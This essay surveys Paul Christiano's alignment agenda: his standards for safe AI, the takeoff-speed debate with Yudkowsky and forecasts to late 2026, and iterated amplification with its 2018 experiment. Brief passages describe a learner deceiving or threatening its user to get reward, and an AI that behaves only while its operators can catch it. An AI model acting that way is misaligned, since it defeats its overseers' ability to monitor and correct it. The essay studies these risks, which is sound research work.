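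A secure method works even if an adversary chooses the circumstances to expose its weaknesses. Researchers therefore need an argument for why a system works, as well as tests showing that it does. Christiano hoped for systems that would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people kept physical control of the hardware and the training process. He did not expect them to perform well on every possible input. He also said he would be content if they resisted adversaries no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce.

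One of his three reasons for setting the bar this high was that when the future is hard to foresee, researchers can easily persuade themselves that a method will probably be fine, and demanding an actual argument makes that harder. Another was that real attackers exist. Once machines enforce the law and machine learning is part of almost all software, anyone with enough money may be able to mount an attack.

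The remaining reason was speed. Technology has usually advanced slowly compared with human planning, so engineers could release a product, see what failed and repair it. Christiano thought it "quite likely" that powerful AI would arrive during or after a period of acceleration, which could undermine "a traditional iterative approach to development". If systems change greatly between a failure and its repair, the repair may be out of date before anyone installs it.

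This forecast counts against reading the agenda as a simple bet on gradual progress. Christiano declined to rely on having time to respond, but the forecast was not of a sudden jump. Progress can accelerate while each leading system remains only somewhat better than the last, as in the slow takeoff he described a year later.

### Competitive: what safety may cost

Christiano focused on how much developers would have to give up to make AI safe, since they could always avoid unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. Ideally, safe AI would be as capable and efficient as the best AI that anyone could build by any means, would not need much extra data or computing power, and would not force developers to avoid particular techniques.

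His more exact test was that the overhead should be sublinear, meaning it should grow more slowly than the system itself. The share of resources used for alignment research and for running the safety method should shrink towards zero as AI becomes more powerful.

Suppose that building an AI takes C units of resources and that one safety method adds 20√C, while another always adds 5%.

| Resources for the AI itself (C) | Extra cost of 20√C | As a share of C | Extra cost at a fixed 5% |
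|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 50,000 |

The first method meets Christiano's test and the second doesn't, although the second costs less until C reaches 160,000. The test describes how costs grow as C increases, and a developer may have to choose a method well before C is that large. Christiano was less strict in an earlier post, also called *Scalable AI control*, where he wrote that a technique that made future AI 1% harder to deploy would seem great, even though a constant 1% is not sublinear.

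Human feedback is one source of extra cost. The slides list semi-supervised learning, in which people label only some of the many examples a system learns from, among the unsolved problems. Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, credited Christiano with proposing the technique as a way to rely less on people.

Christiano had two reasons for wanting competitive methods. The first was again about honesty. If a method forbids developers to use some technique, researchers can tell at once that it isn't fully competitive, but they can't easily tell how large the handicap will be and may underestimate it. This reason would hold even if the world had only one AI developer.

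The second standard, competitiveness, depends on what rivals do. A developer can't adopt a safer but less efficient method alone, because by default whoever accepts the most risk will build the most efficient AI. Governments could require all developers to use safer methods, but a country that held back its own AI industry might fall behind a less careful one. Any reduction in the loss of efficiency makes an agreement easier to reach. In 2019 Christiano developed a related argument, the strategy-stealing assumption, about whether aligned AI could compete with unaligned AI by copying its strategies.

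Competitiveness is most urgent when many developers are close together, as they would tend to be on a smooth frontier. In the example above, two developers might each have 10,000 units to spend. The careful one, using the first method, has about 8,200 left for the AI itself, so its system is probably weaker. If it had 20,000 units, it could cover safety and still put about 17,400 into the AI, well above what its rival could.

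In the 2017 essay, Christiano wrote that a less careful country might overtake a cautious one, which assumes that it is close enough to do so, but he didn't say that gradual progress would keep rivals close. *Prosaic AI alignment* even describes a few defectors who "rapidly overtake" the majority. A reader who believed in fast takeoff could accept his case for competitive methods, at least for the period before one project pulled far ahead.

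### Scalable: methods that survive better learning

A scalable method continues to work just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Christiano compared this with Yudkowsky's "omnipotence test", which an AI passes if it would still be safe even if it could do anything at all. He thought the scalability standard ruled out handwritten reward functions, and probably also attempts to build in detailed assumptions about human values.

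The earlier *Scalable AI control* post gives two examples of methods that fail. In the first, a user rewards a learner by pressing a button. This becomes less safe as AI improves, because the oversight problem appears once the learner is better at a task than the user, and the learner may also find that it can deceive or threaten the user into pressing the button. In the second, a car learns to drive by copying a person. People take a few hundred milliseconds to react to brake lights, and the car copies this delay however good its learning algorithm becomes, so it falls behind cars trained in other ways.

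Christiano also warned that there is "no unified spectrum" of capability along which AI advances. A method can scale with faster computers but fail when somebody invents a different kind of learning, so researchers need to say which improvements they have in mind. He suggested starting with foreseeable ones, such as faster computers and better optimisation. To study these, he assumed that reinforcement learning, broadly understood, would remain dominant and that nobody would get better at designing rewards. He made these assumptions to expose problems in the design of rewards, though he considered the first plausible but unlikely and the second implausible. He guessed that no special effort would be needed, because people would learn to make AI do what they wanted by the time they could make it do much at all.

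In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano gave several reasons to demand scalability anyway. Researchers can't easily tell when an unscalable method will break down. If the method needs constant repair to keep up with better learning, the repairs cost money, and developers may have to choose between safety and capability. And if researchers expect the problem to become easy once they have more computing power, they should be able to explain now how that power will help, and a precise enough explanation would itself be a scalable proposal.

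He also considered the possibility that AI would progress rapidly, especially if AI systems were doing much of the research. Developers might then "literally confront" rapidly changing capabilities and would want a method that kept working as they changed. Unlike the passage on acceleration, this one is conditional. He wanted methods that could cope with rapid progress, but he did not say here how likely he thought it was.

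A scalable method may still need smooth training. ALBA, for instance, could in principle cope with any improvement in its learning algorithm, but only if the algorithm's power could still be adjusted in small steps. Christiano's standard protects against learning becoming more powerful, but a more powerful algorithm may no longer be easy to adjust this way.

Other researchers soon set themselves the same requirement. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, puts "scalable" first among three properties a solution should have and treats anything less as a stopgap. Its method also resembles Christiano's, in that agents trained at one stage help the user evaluate the next agent.

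### Shah's objection: perhaps impossible, perhaps unnecessary

Christiano knew that the standards might be impossible to meet, but he saw no fundamental obstacle yet and thought that people are bad at judging in advance what is impossible. If there was an obstacle, he wanted to understand it, so that researchers could weaken the goals as little as necessary and society could prepare for AI that it could not fully align. He had replied similarly in 2016 to MIRI researchers who thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible, saying that strong evidence for their view might persuade machine-learning researchers to change course or coordinate.

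Shah was not convinced by the essay when Christiano republished it in January 2019. He liked the three research directions, though he couldn't see how existing work on robustness would make an agent trained by iterated amplification reliable. His main doubt was that the standards looked very hard to meet and did not seem strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano planned to aim high and lower the target if researchers found an obstacle, but Shah pointed out that they might never find one even if the target was impossible. They could spend years trying to build a system they knew to be robust, without succeeding or learning why they had failed, while the systems people actually trained turned out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically.

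Shah traced this doubt to his pessimism about conceptual thinking, which seemed to be the main way to discover a fundamental obstacle. He was less confident in the view when he put it that way, because he could think of a few cases where conceptual thinking had been very important.

His objection weakens Christiano's answer, which depends on failure being informative. A proof that no secure method exists would be valuable, but ten years without a result might mean only that the problem is hard. The objection does less damage to the case for the standards as a precaution. Christiano guessed that AI would probably turn out well without special work, and he wanted the work done in case he was wrong.

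How much researchers need the standards depends partly on the pace of progress. According to AI Impacts' summary of an interview with Shah, he had more faith than MIRI that AI researchers would fix problems as they came up. That approach is enough only if the early problems are survivable and the fixes arrive before much stronger systems do. If progress accelerates as Christiano expected, researchers will have less time for fixes and a greater need for methods they already have good reason to trust.

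## “Takeoff speeds”: the February 2018 case for gradual progress

Christiano published his first oversight proposal, ALBA, two years before *Takeoff speeds*, his full argument for gradual progress. In the alignment essays he wrote in between, he came closest to a forecast in February 2017, when he remarked that powerful AI would quite likely arrive during or after a period of acceleration. Several years of acceleration is much of what he later meant by slow takeoff, but in 2017 he did not defend the prediction or propose a way to test it.

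The economist Robin Hanson had already argued for gradual progress in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson expected many small improvements spread across the economy, while Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself and outpace everyone else. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander described Christiano as having replaced Hanson as the leading gradualist, reviving some of the old arguments and adding new ones.

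Christiano regarded Hanson as a typical believer in slow takeoff but disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that intelligence is messy and has many parts. He thought these claims distracted from the best argument. Hanson also expected the first powerful AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which Christiano's case did not require.

### A slightly worse AI comes first

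Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. He added that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power.

The profit motive connects the two claims. Christiano argued that if a company could raise a given sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could almost certainly have profited by spending half as much six months earlier on an AI that could merely transform the world. That developer would have had six months of enormous profits, and anyone who waited to build the more powerful AI would have lost to them.

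In the discussion after the essay, a reader restated the argument in terms of trade-offs, and Christiano called the summary accurate. Developers trade off many qualities against each other, such as a system's generality and speed. At any time they can achieve only certain combinations, and as they all push against this limit, it should move outwards gradually.

Christiano also argued that slow takeoff means AI matters sooner. In the fast scenario, he wrote, economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In the slow one, "merely very powerful" AI might first produce growth of 50%, probably some years before growth reaches 100%. So for any given arrival date of superintelligence, slow takeoff brings more upheaval beforehand, and he thought safety planning should account for this.

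The two camps disagreed less about calendar time than their labels suggest. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in the same discussion that the institute expected AGI to destroy or save the world within five years of its invention. He thought the real disagreement with Christiano was about whether the systems immediately before AGI would be nearly as good as AGI in every strategically important way.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

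Christiano made the forecast testable by stating it in terms of world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

Output doubles in eight years if it grows by about 9% a year, in four years at about 19%, in two years at about 41% and in one year at 100%. Christiano put world growth in 2021 at 3% to 4%, which means a doubling in roughly twenty years. Even an eight-year doubling would need more than twice that rate.

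The four-year period has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any explosion would pass, since four years that include a one-year doubling normally include a doubling overall. Three invented paths show how the test works:

| Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Output at the end (start = 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16%, 25%, 40%, 65% | 3.35 | Slow takeoff |
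| 5%, 8%, 20%, 60% | 2.18 | Slow takeoff |
| 4%, 5%, 6%, 10% | 1.27 | Fast takeoff |

In the middle row, growth is above 10% for only two years before the economy doubles in a single year, yet this still counts as slow takeoff.

Christiano had meant to set the threshold at a change more abrupt than any in history. AI Impacts then examined one series of estimates of past output and found two apparent exceptions, both from around the agricultural revolution. In each, output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong, though he suspected that better estimates would make those jumps look more gradual.

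Christiano gave fast takeoff, as he defined it, a probability of about 30%, and gave perhaps 10% to 20% to the more extreme kind of jump that Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument for a sudden jump comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and their brains still have much in common, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. If a small change to the brain made that much difference, a small change to an AI might too.

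Christiano replied that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. A process can improve steadily at what it selects for while other qualities change abruptly. An airline that buys aircraft for fuel economy, for example, may see economy improve by 1% a year while a single new engine halves the noise in the cabin. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so he expected usefulness to rise more evenly.

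He also argued that there is a limit to how much the gap should change someone's mind. Suppose that before looking at chimpanzees, someone gives this explanation a probability p of being true, and that it would fully account for the gap. Then the gap had at least a probability p of appearing even if intelligence is an ordinary technology, so seeing it can multiply the odds that intelligence is unusually prone to jumps by at most 1/p. If p is 50%, the odds can at most double.

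A reader asked whether the reply also covered differences between people. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size but was vastly better than most people at technical work. Christiano thought the reply still applied but was weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability. He compared the gap to making a car 50% faster and looked up how long the land speed record had taken to improve by that much. The intervals were shorter than he expected, so he wrote that the analogy seemed to undermine his point and that he no longer thought it was a good one.

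Yudkowsky objected to the reply itself. He argued that evolution produced humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to something like a chimpanzee. The human brain evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet it later proved general enough for nuclear physics. So there are designs in which a modest change brings many abilities at once. Such designs are possible whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers could come across one too.

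Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, discussed the same reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He identified two questions it depends on. The first is whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and evolution missed them because it wasn't selecting for that ability. The second is whether human developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AIs.

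The second question is the harder one for Christiano. Developers follow benchmarks and customers, so they might neglect for years an ability that does little for either. Whoever finally added it could produce a jump much like the human one. Ngo regarded all these arguments as speculative, and working through them moved him only a little towards very fast takeoff.

Christiano's reply weakens the chimpanzee comparison as evidence for a jump, but it gives much less support for expecting smooth progress. That depends on how thoroughly developers search for improvements, which we can't determine from human evolution.

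### Missing ingredients and thresholds

Takeoff could also be fast if AI remained limited until someone found a "secret sauce", a crucial insight that suddenly made it powerful. Christiano thought few technologies had developed this way. Past AI applications, which he considered the closest comparison, had depended relatively little on single insights. He asked believers in fast takeoff for their best historical examples.

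He granted that nuclear weapons were an exception. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, about 3,400 times its own weight. No chemical explosive had come close to that ratio. The jump came from a physical threshold, because a nuclear chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. It shows that a technology can leap, but one case is little evidence of how often to expect it.

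Another reader suggested looking at algorithms, where a new method sometimes changes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with its size, making a hopeless task easy. Christiano said that his view would probably change a lot if such advances had often had large economic effects, and that even one example would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff. The reader had come across a case in research but thought it too specialised to matter commercially.

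Some people expect the threshold to be universality, the ability to learn and reason about anything given enough time. They imagine early AI as a handicapped human whose handicap slowly shrinks until, one day, the AI can do everything. Christiano objected that developers would not wait for the handicap to disappear. If universality is valuable, developers will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it early, so the first universal systems should be weak in other respects. He thought people could already build universal AIs in 2018, but that these would be too slow to be worth having.

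Yudkowsky found it plausible that generality would first appear in a crude system. But this doesn't establish how long the system would stay crude. If its developers respond by giving it a hundred times as much computing power, it may not stay crude long enough to double the world economy over four years.

Christiano said least about the argument that understanding "clicks", so that a system goes from grasping very little to nearly everything because all the pieces depend on one another. He wrote that he didn't yet understand the argument and wasn't sure it had any merit.

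### Self-improvement, training runs and deployment

An AI that is good at AI research could build a better AI, which could build a better one still. Christiano accepted that this feedback would eventually be very fast, but he argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it, so the feedback would build up over time.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this directly on 14 and 15 September 2021. Yudkowsky first went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat, and then the two debated it. They published the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky's counterexample was again a chain reaction, where a small change in the input can completely change the outcome. If every thousand neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, only about one in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations. If they lead to 1,001, which is about 0.2%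 more, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start.

Christiano responded by asking when AI would overtake people as the main source of progress. He thought this would happen when AI was contributing about as much as they were, at a pace they would still recognise. Suppose AI doubles the whole field's productivity after twelve months, again after six more, and again after three more. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to two years, by which time progress is explosive without having jumped at any point. For AI to overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, it would somehow have to play no part in research through all the earlier stages.

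Christiano thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. A law, a safety pause or a company's secrecy could in principle create that situation.

A related worry is that a model can go from useless to impressive within a single training run. Christiano thought this had little bearing on takeoff because other developers would already have trained and used slightly weaker models. He was defending a smooth frontier here, and unlike ALBA, his argument did not need smooth training within each run.

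Christiano also did not expect deployment to produce a jump. AI in 2018 took a long time to put to use and very powerful AI would take very little, so he expected AI of intermediate ability to take an intermediate time. He also doubted that output would leap when the last human left a process, which some people expected because it would remove a bottleneck. He thought that by then humans would be improving the output only modestly, and that a firm would usually have already removed staff who added 10% to quality but made everything ten times slower.

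Yudkowsky thought this ignored the law. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it, so designing it in an hour would save almost no time. Regulation would also limit the effects of somewhat better AI in housing, medicine and transport. On this view, AI would have little economic effect until it was powerful enough to bypass governments altogether. Christiano listed things that AI could help produce, including factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and thought it unlikely that every country would forbid them.

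### Yudkowsky's general objection, and the bets

Most of Yudkowsky's comments object to inferring a smooth effect from a smooth cause. An AI may have 95% of its successor's technology but nowhere near 95% of its successor's effect. He asked where there was a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and was now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. Similarly, Bitcoin had no predecessor with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

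In one of these examples, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. If it becomes able to hide everything, it loses that reason, so a rise of a few percentage points in its ability to hide could change its behaviour completely. This can happen even if capabilities improve smoothly, and operators who watched only the earlier system would see nothing wrong.

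The two also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. Yudkowsky said it contained little new technology and still broke the trend. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a field moves from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that even then AlphaGo was only a few years ahead of the trend. He thought powerful AI would be different because the industry would already have invested trillions of dollars, leaving no easy gains for a newcomer. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

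Yudkowsky doubted that heavy spending would cover every promising route. The world spent a great deal on transport before 1903, but very little of it on what the Wright brothers were doing. An AI industry could likewise spend a trillion dollars on products while a small team found something more powerful by a route the industry had neglected. Christiano's argument therefore requires a large industry that also spends its money in the right places.

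Christiano complained in turn that Yudkowsky kept describing past events as surprises for gradualists without predicting any in advance. Christiano predicted that AI coding assistants would become useful gradually, and that the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that growth on that scale, if AI clearly caused it, would look much more like the future Christiano expected.

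In a later exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one sharper disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave AI less than a 4% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025, which he later raised to 8%. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. By these figures, the result should at least double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, and it shows that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress. It is weaker evidence of a jump, because AI could have reached that level early by improving quickly and smoothly.

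### Is world output the right measure?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to using economic output at all to measure takeoff speed. People care about takeoff speed because they want to know how much warning they will have and how much they can still change. But they could lose control of events before AI visibly affects economic growth, so growth figures might not show whether they had time to act.

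In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson distinguished "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI's abilities improve around the arrival of AGI, from "impact takeoff", how quickly its effects grow in some part of the world. Decisions about deployment affect impact takeoff much more. His estimates for capabilities takeoff depend on how much computation training AGI would require. If it would take about 10³¹ calculations using 2020 algorithms, rather than the 10³⁶ in his main forecast, he put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 40%, and less than three years at about 70%.

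The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* pointed out that even steady growth in AI can produce a late surge in output, because AI may grow quickly for years while it is too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Christiano replied with a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output takes that increase just past a doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

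Annual tripling of AI output is close to the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output grows fivefold each year, the economy first doubles within a single year when AI output starts that year at a third of human output. The total has grown by only about a third over the previous four years, apart from ordinary growth, so the takeoff is fast even though AI output hasn't jumped any more than it does with tripling.

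Christiano thought that AI output was growing faster than threefold when he wrote this. He expected the real economy to slow this growth, mainly because people and AI produce more together than they would separately. But he now put the probability of fast takeoff at 40% to 50%, almost all of it on outcomes close to the line between slow and fast. His probability for more extreme jumps had fallen below 10%. He had become less sure that takeoff would be slow by the economic test, but more sure that progress would be continuous.

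He also tried to use AI revenue as evidence about takeoff speed before any doubling occurs. He supposed that fast takeoff could begin when general AI systems were earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, and spread the probability evenly over those six factors of ten. Reaching $1 billion without a fast takeoff would rule out a third of the range, which multiplies the odds for slow takeoff by 3/2. Reaching $100 billion would rule out two thirds and multiply the odds by three.

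The researcher Steven Byrnes rejected the calculation. He believed in fast takeoff because of what future AI would be able to do, and this belief implied nothing about how much other software would earn first. Everyone had also long known that there was at least a billion dollars of work for such software, in translation for instance. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect that weaker AI won't transform the world first, and should become less confident as weaker AI's effects grow. That seems right once revenue is in the trillions, but it is much less convincing at a billion, which both sides could have predicted.

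Kokotajlo saw a conflict between short timelines and the economic test. If human-level AI were to arrive in 2030, the world economy should have doubled between 2025 and 2028, and growth should already be accelerating. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano had said that AGI within ten years would probably mean fast takeoff. This fits Christiano's defence in the exchange about output, where he wrote that he found it easy to imagine AI adding trillions of dollars before superintelligence because he expected transformative AI in the 2030s, not the 2020s.

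### The forecast in late 2026

World output has not yet doubled within four years or within one, so the test has no result. Growth is still far below the 19% a year needed to double output in four years. Even the US economy, at the centre of the boom in AI investment, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a government estimate that Axios reported in November.

AI's abilities have meanwhile improved faster than before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the length of task a model can complete by how long the task takes a skilled person. It used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Its updated estimate, discussed in *METR Time Horizons*, was that the length doubled about every three and a half months for models from 2024 onwards, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

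Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But one of its four measures, based on unusual machine-learning problems, fitted a single straight line throughout. That measure gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that recent training had not concentrated on work of that kind.

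More recent evidence comes from two companies. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although the usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. A month earlier Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one model's above-trend score to extra computing power and investment.

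Both findings can be correct, since they concern different companies and different measures. A lower loss on code doesn't necessarily mean an equal gain in useful work, and DeepMind's steady index might not reflect an improvement in methods that hasn't yet reached finished models. DeepMind's position may also have changed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in recent gains.

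METR's figure shows a sharp change in the rate of progress, but not a sudden jump in capability. This fits Christiano's 2021 prediction that the rate would change somewhat rapidly once AI contributed as much to research as people did, though a sevenfold change within months is steep. The two reports together are a bigger problem for the idea of a smooth frontier. If one company speeds up that much while its rivals stay on trend, the gap between them will grow even without a sudden leap.

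Christiano now expects AI progress to be very fast. In September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that full automation of AI research could easily take from several months to several years. He thought it might set off a rapid intelligence explosion, with more progress in algorithms in six months than in the roughly nine years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

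Christiano went further in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on 16 November. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down, and said the risk of AI taking over in that time looked more like 10% than 1%.

If that one-in-three chance came about and output then began to double every year, his economic forecast would almost certainly fail. After three years of growth at 3%, output would have to grow by 83% in the fourth to complete a four-year doubling in time. The steps from one model to the next could still be small, and a laboratory might still be able to use each model to check its successor. But the laboratory would have weeks or months for work that Christiano had once expected to take years.

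## Iterated amplification: the algorithm and the 2018 experiment

While developing his case for gradual takeoff, Christiano also simplified ALBA into iterated amplification. The new scheme keeps ALBA's two alternating steps, in which copies of an agent help form a stronger overseer and the overseer then trains a new agent. But in a 2018 test, Christiano and two colleagues trained a single model continuously and dropped ALBA's limit on each agent's ability.

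### Capability amplification and HCH

Christiano began with the bootstrapping step, which he treated as a research problem of its own in *Capability amplification*, an essay of 2 October 2016. He renamed the step "capability amplification" because people used "bootstrapping" for too many other things. Nobody can write down exactly what a powerful AI ought to do, so Christiano proposed defining a procedure that turns any decision-maker into a better one and applying it repeatedly.

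His example is a question-answering system, A, that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds can still use A to find out. The person asks how to measure solubility, and A answers that it is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks about each substance, and A gives 360 grams per litre for salt and 2 kilograms per litre for sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and A together form the amplified system, A⁺, which has answered a question that A alone could not.

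A⁺ can be very wasteful. Christiano supposed that A takes a second to run and A⁺ may take a day, which allows up to 86,400 sequential calls to A.

Christiano called a system C reachable from A if a chain of systems leads from A to C in which each is no better than the amplified version of the one before it. This is close to ALBA's rule that each new agent must be weaker than the overseer built from the last. His definition doesn't specify how large the steps should be or how long they should take. He also defined an obstruction, a dividing line that repeated amplification can never cross.

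To look for obstructions, it helps to imagine amplification continuing for ever. In January 2016, a month before ALBA, Christiano described something very like the result, which he called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. In effect, the person consults a model of themselves, which consults further models, and so on without end. If everyone in this tree asks ten questions, the original person and the first six layers of helpers total 1,111,111 people.

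Nobody could run HCH, but it is the ideal that the process is meant to approximate. Christiano argued that, under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification converges on something very similar to HCH, so the method cannot do any task beyond that limit.

He gave a worrying candidate for such a task, in which copies of a person who has never encountered calculus each work for one day and together have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. A day may be too short for any copy to learn the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many copies, who must still write correct sentences about it. Christiano called this a hard problem and left it open.

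### AlphaGo Zero and Cotra's account

A year later, Christiano found a working example of the loop he had in mind. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games. One part of the program predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and these predictions guide a search of 1,600 steps. The program plays the move the search selects, and training teaches the first part to predict that move without searching. Better predictions improve the next search, which supplies better moves to learn from.

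In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, from October 2017, Christiano described AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for his strategy. The program's search is a form of amplification, and training the program to guess the result without searching is distillation. He suggested that outside Go, developers could apply a question-answering model several times, first to break a question into pieces and then to answer each piece.

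A reader pointed out that amplification has no equivalent of the final result in Go, which keeps AlphaGo Zero's judgement tied to reality because somebody eventually wins even if both players move badly. In amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how a person combines the smaller answers, so mistakes could in principle compound. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiment.

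Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* is the most widely read explanation of the scheme. The algorithm repeatedly replaces the model A with Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where H is the same human throughout. In Cotra's example of a personal assistant, the first model learns to imitate a human assistant. The human then uses copies of the model to do the job better, asking one to schedule the client's meetings, another to order lunch and a third to balance the budget. The next model learns to do the work of the human and these copies, but faster.

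Cotra listed three conditions that the scheme seemed to need. Distillation and amplification must each preserve alignment. At least some people must also be able, with unlimited time, memory and similarly intelligent assistants, to solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. Cotra expected the finished model to need about the same resources to run as an ordinary one but left open how much training would require.

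Cotra did not discuss takeoff or the speed of AI progress. But Cotra assumed that the first model would already have nearly human-level abilities, which would mean developers couldn't begin until AI was very advanced. According to a reader, Christiano had said in another discussion that he would probably correct this point. The 2018 experiment, by contrast, started with an untrained model.

### The training loop

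Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the scheme into a program. They called the expert H and the model X. Amplifyᴴ(X) is the two working together: H receives a question, puts a series of sub-questions to X, and decides on an answer after seeing the replies. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers questions with X's help, and the program records each sub-question and final answer that H gives.
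2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers a much larger number of questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the answers from the third process directly, without asking any sub-questions.

H′ is meant to save the expert's time. It only has to learn how to divide questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve whole problems. The expert still has to keep providing new records, because X's replies change as X improves.

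At first, X answers at random, so together they can answer only the questions that H can answer alone. Once X learns to answer those, H can use X's answers to solve slightly harder questions, which X then learns as well. The combined system remains, in the paper's words, "modestly smarter than X working on its own".

The tree of sub-questions exists only during training, and even then the program works through just one level at a time. The finished model may solve problems in a completely different way. If everything goes well, its answers approximate those of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

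### Five tasks and one question worked through

In the experiment, H was a short hand-written algorithm, not a person. Christiano and colleagues chose five mathematical tasks for which they knew the right answers, but they did not give X those answers. The problems grew from size 8 to size 64 during training.

| Task | What X has to answer | How H divides the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
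| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many repeats of one shuffle | Asks twice about half as many repeats | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined by other variables | Asks for the values of those variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by a group of connected points | Finds a point nearer the label and asks about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Asks for the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
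| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fills the first gap with 0, then with 1, and adds | 10,000 |

The first task is the easiest to follow by hand. In one example, eight lockers each contain a slip with the number of another locker. Locker 1 leads to 5, then to 2, 7, 3, 8, 4, 6 and back to 1. The problem is to find which locker someone reaches after 13 moves from locker 1.

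H asks X where six moves from locker 1 lead, and X says locker 4. H asks where six moves from locker 4 lead, and X says locker 3. H opens locker 3, finds the number 8, and gives that as the answer.

X can answer questions about six-move trails because H earlier divided those into two three-move trails, from 1 to 7 and from 7 to 4. It can answer questions about three-move trails because H answered those by opening three lockers. X therefore learns to answer for three moves, then six, then thirteen, although H never follows a trail more than three moves. After training, X should answer "8" at once.

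Errors can build up in this arrangement, as they could in ALBA. A trail of 32 to 63 moves depends on five levels of learning, and each level needs two correct answers from the one below. If X reproduced its overseer's answer 99% of the time at each level and every slip ruined the result, it would get only 73% of the longest trails right. At 99.9%, it would get 97% of them right. Christiano and colleagues found that the combined system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, but the loss was small enough for X to learn the task.

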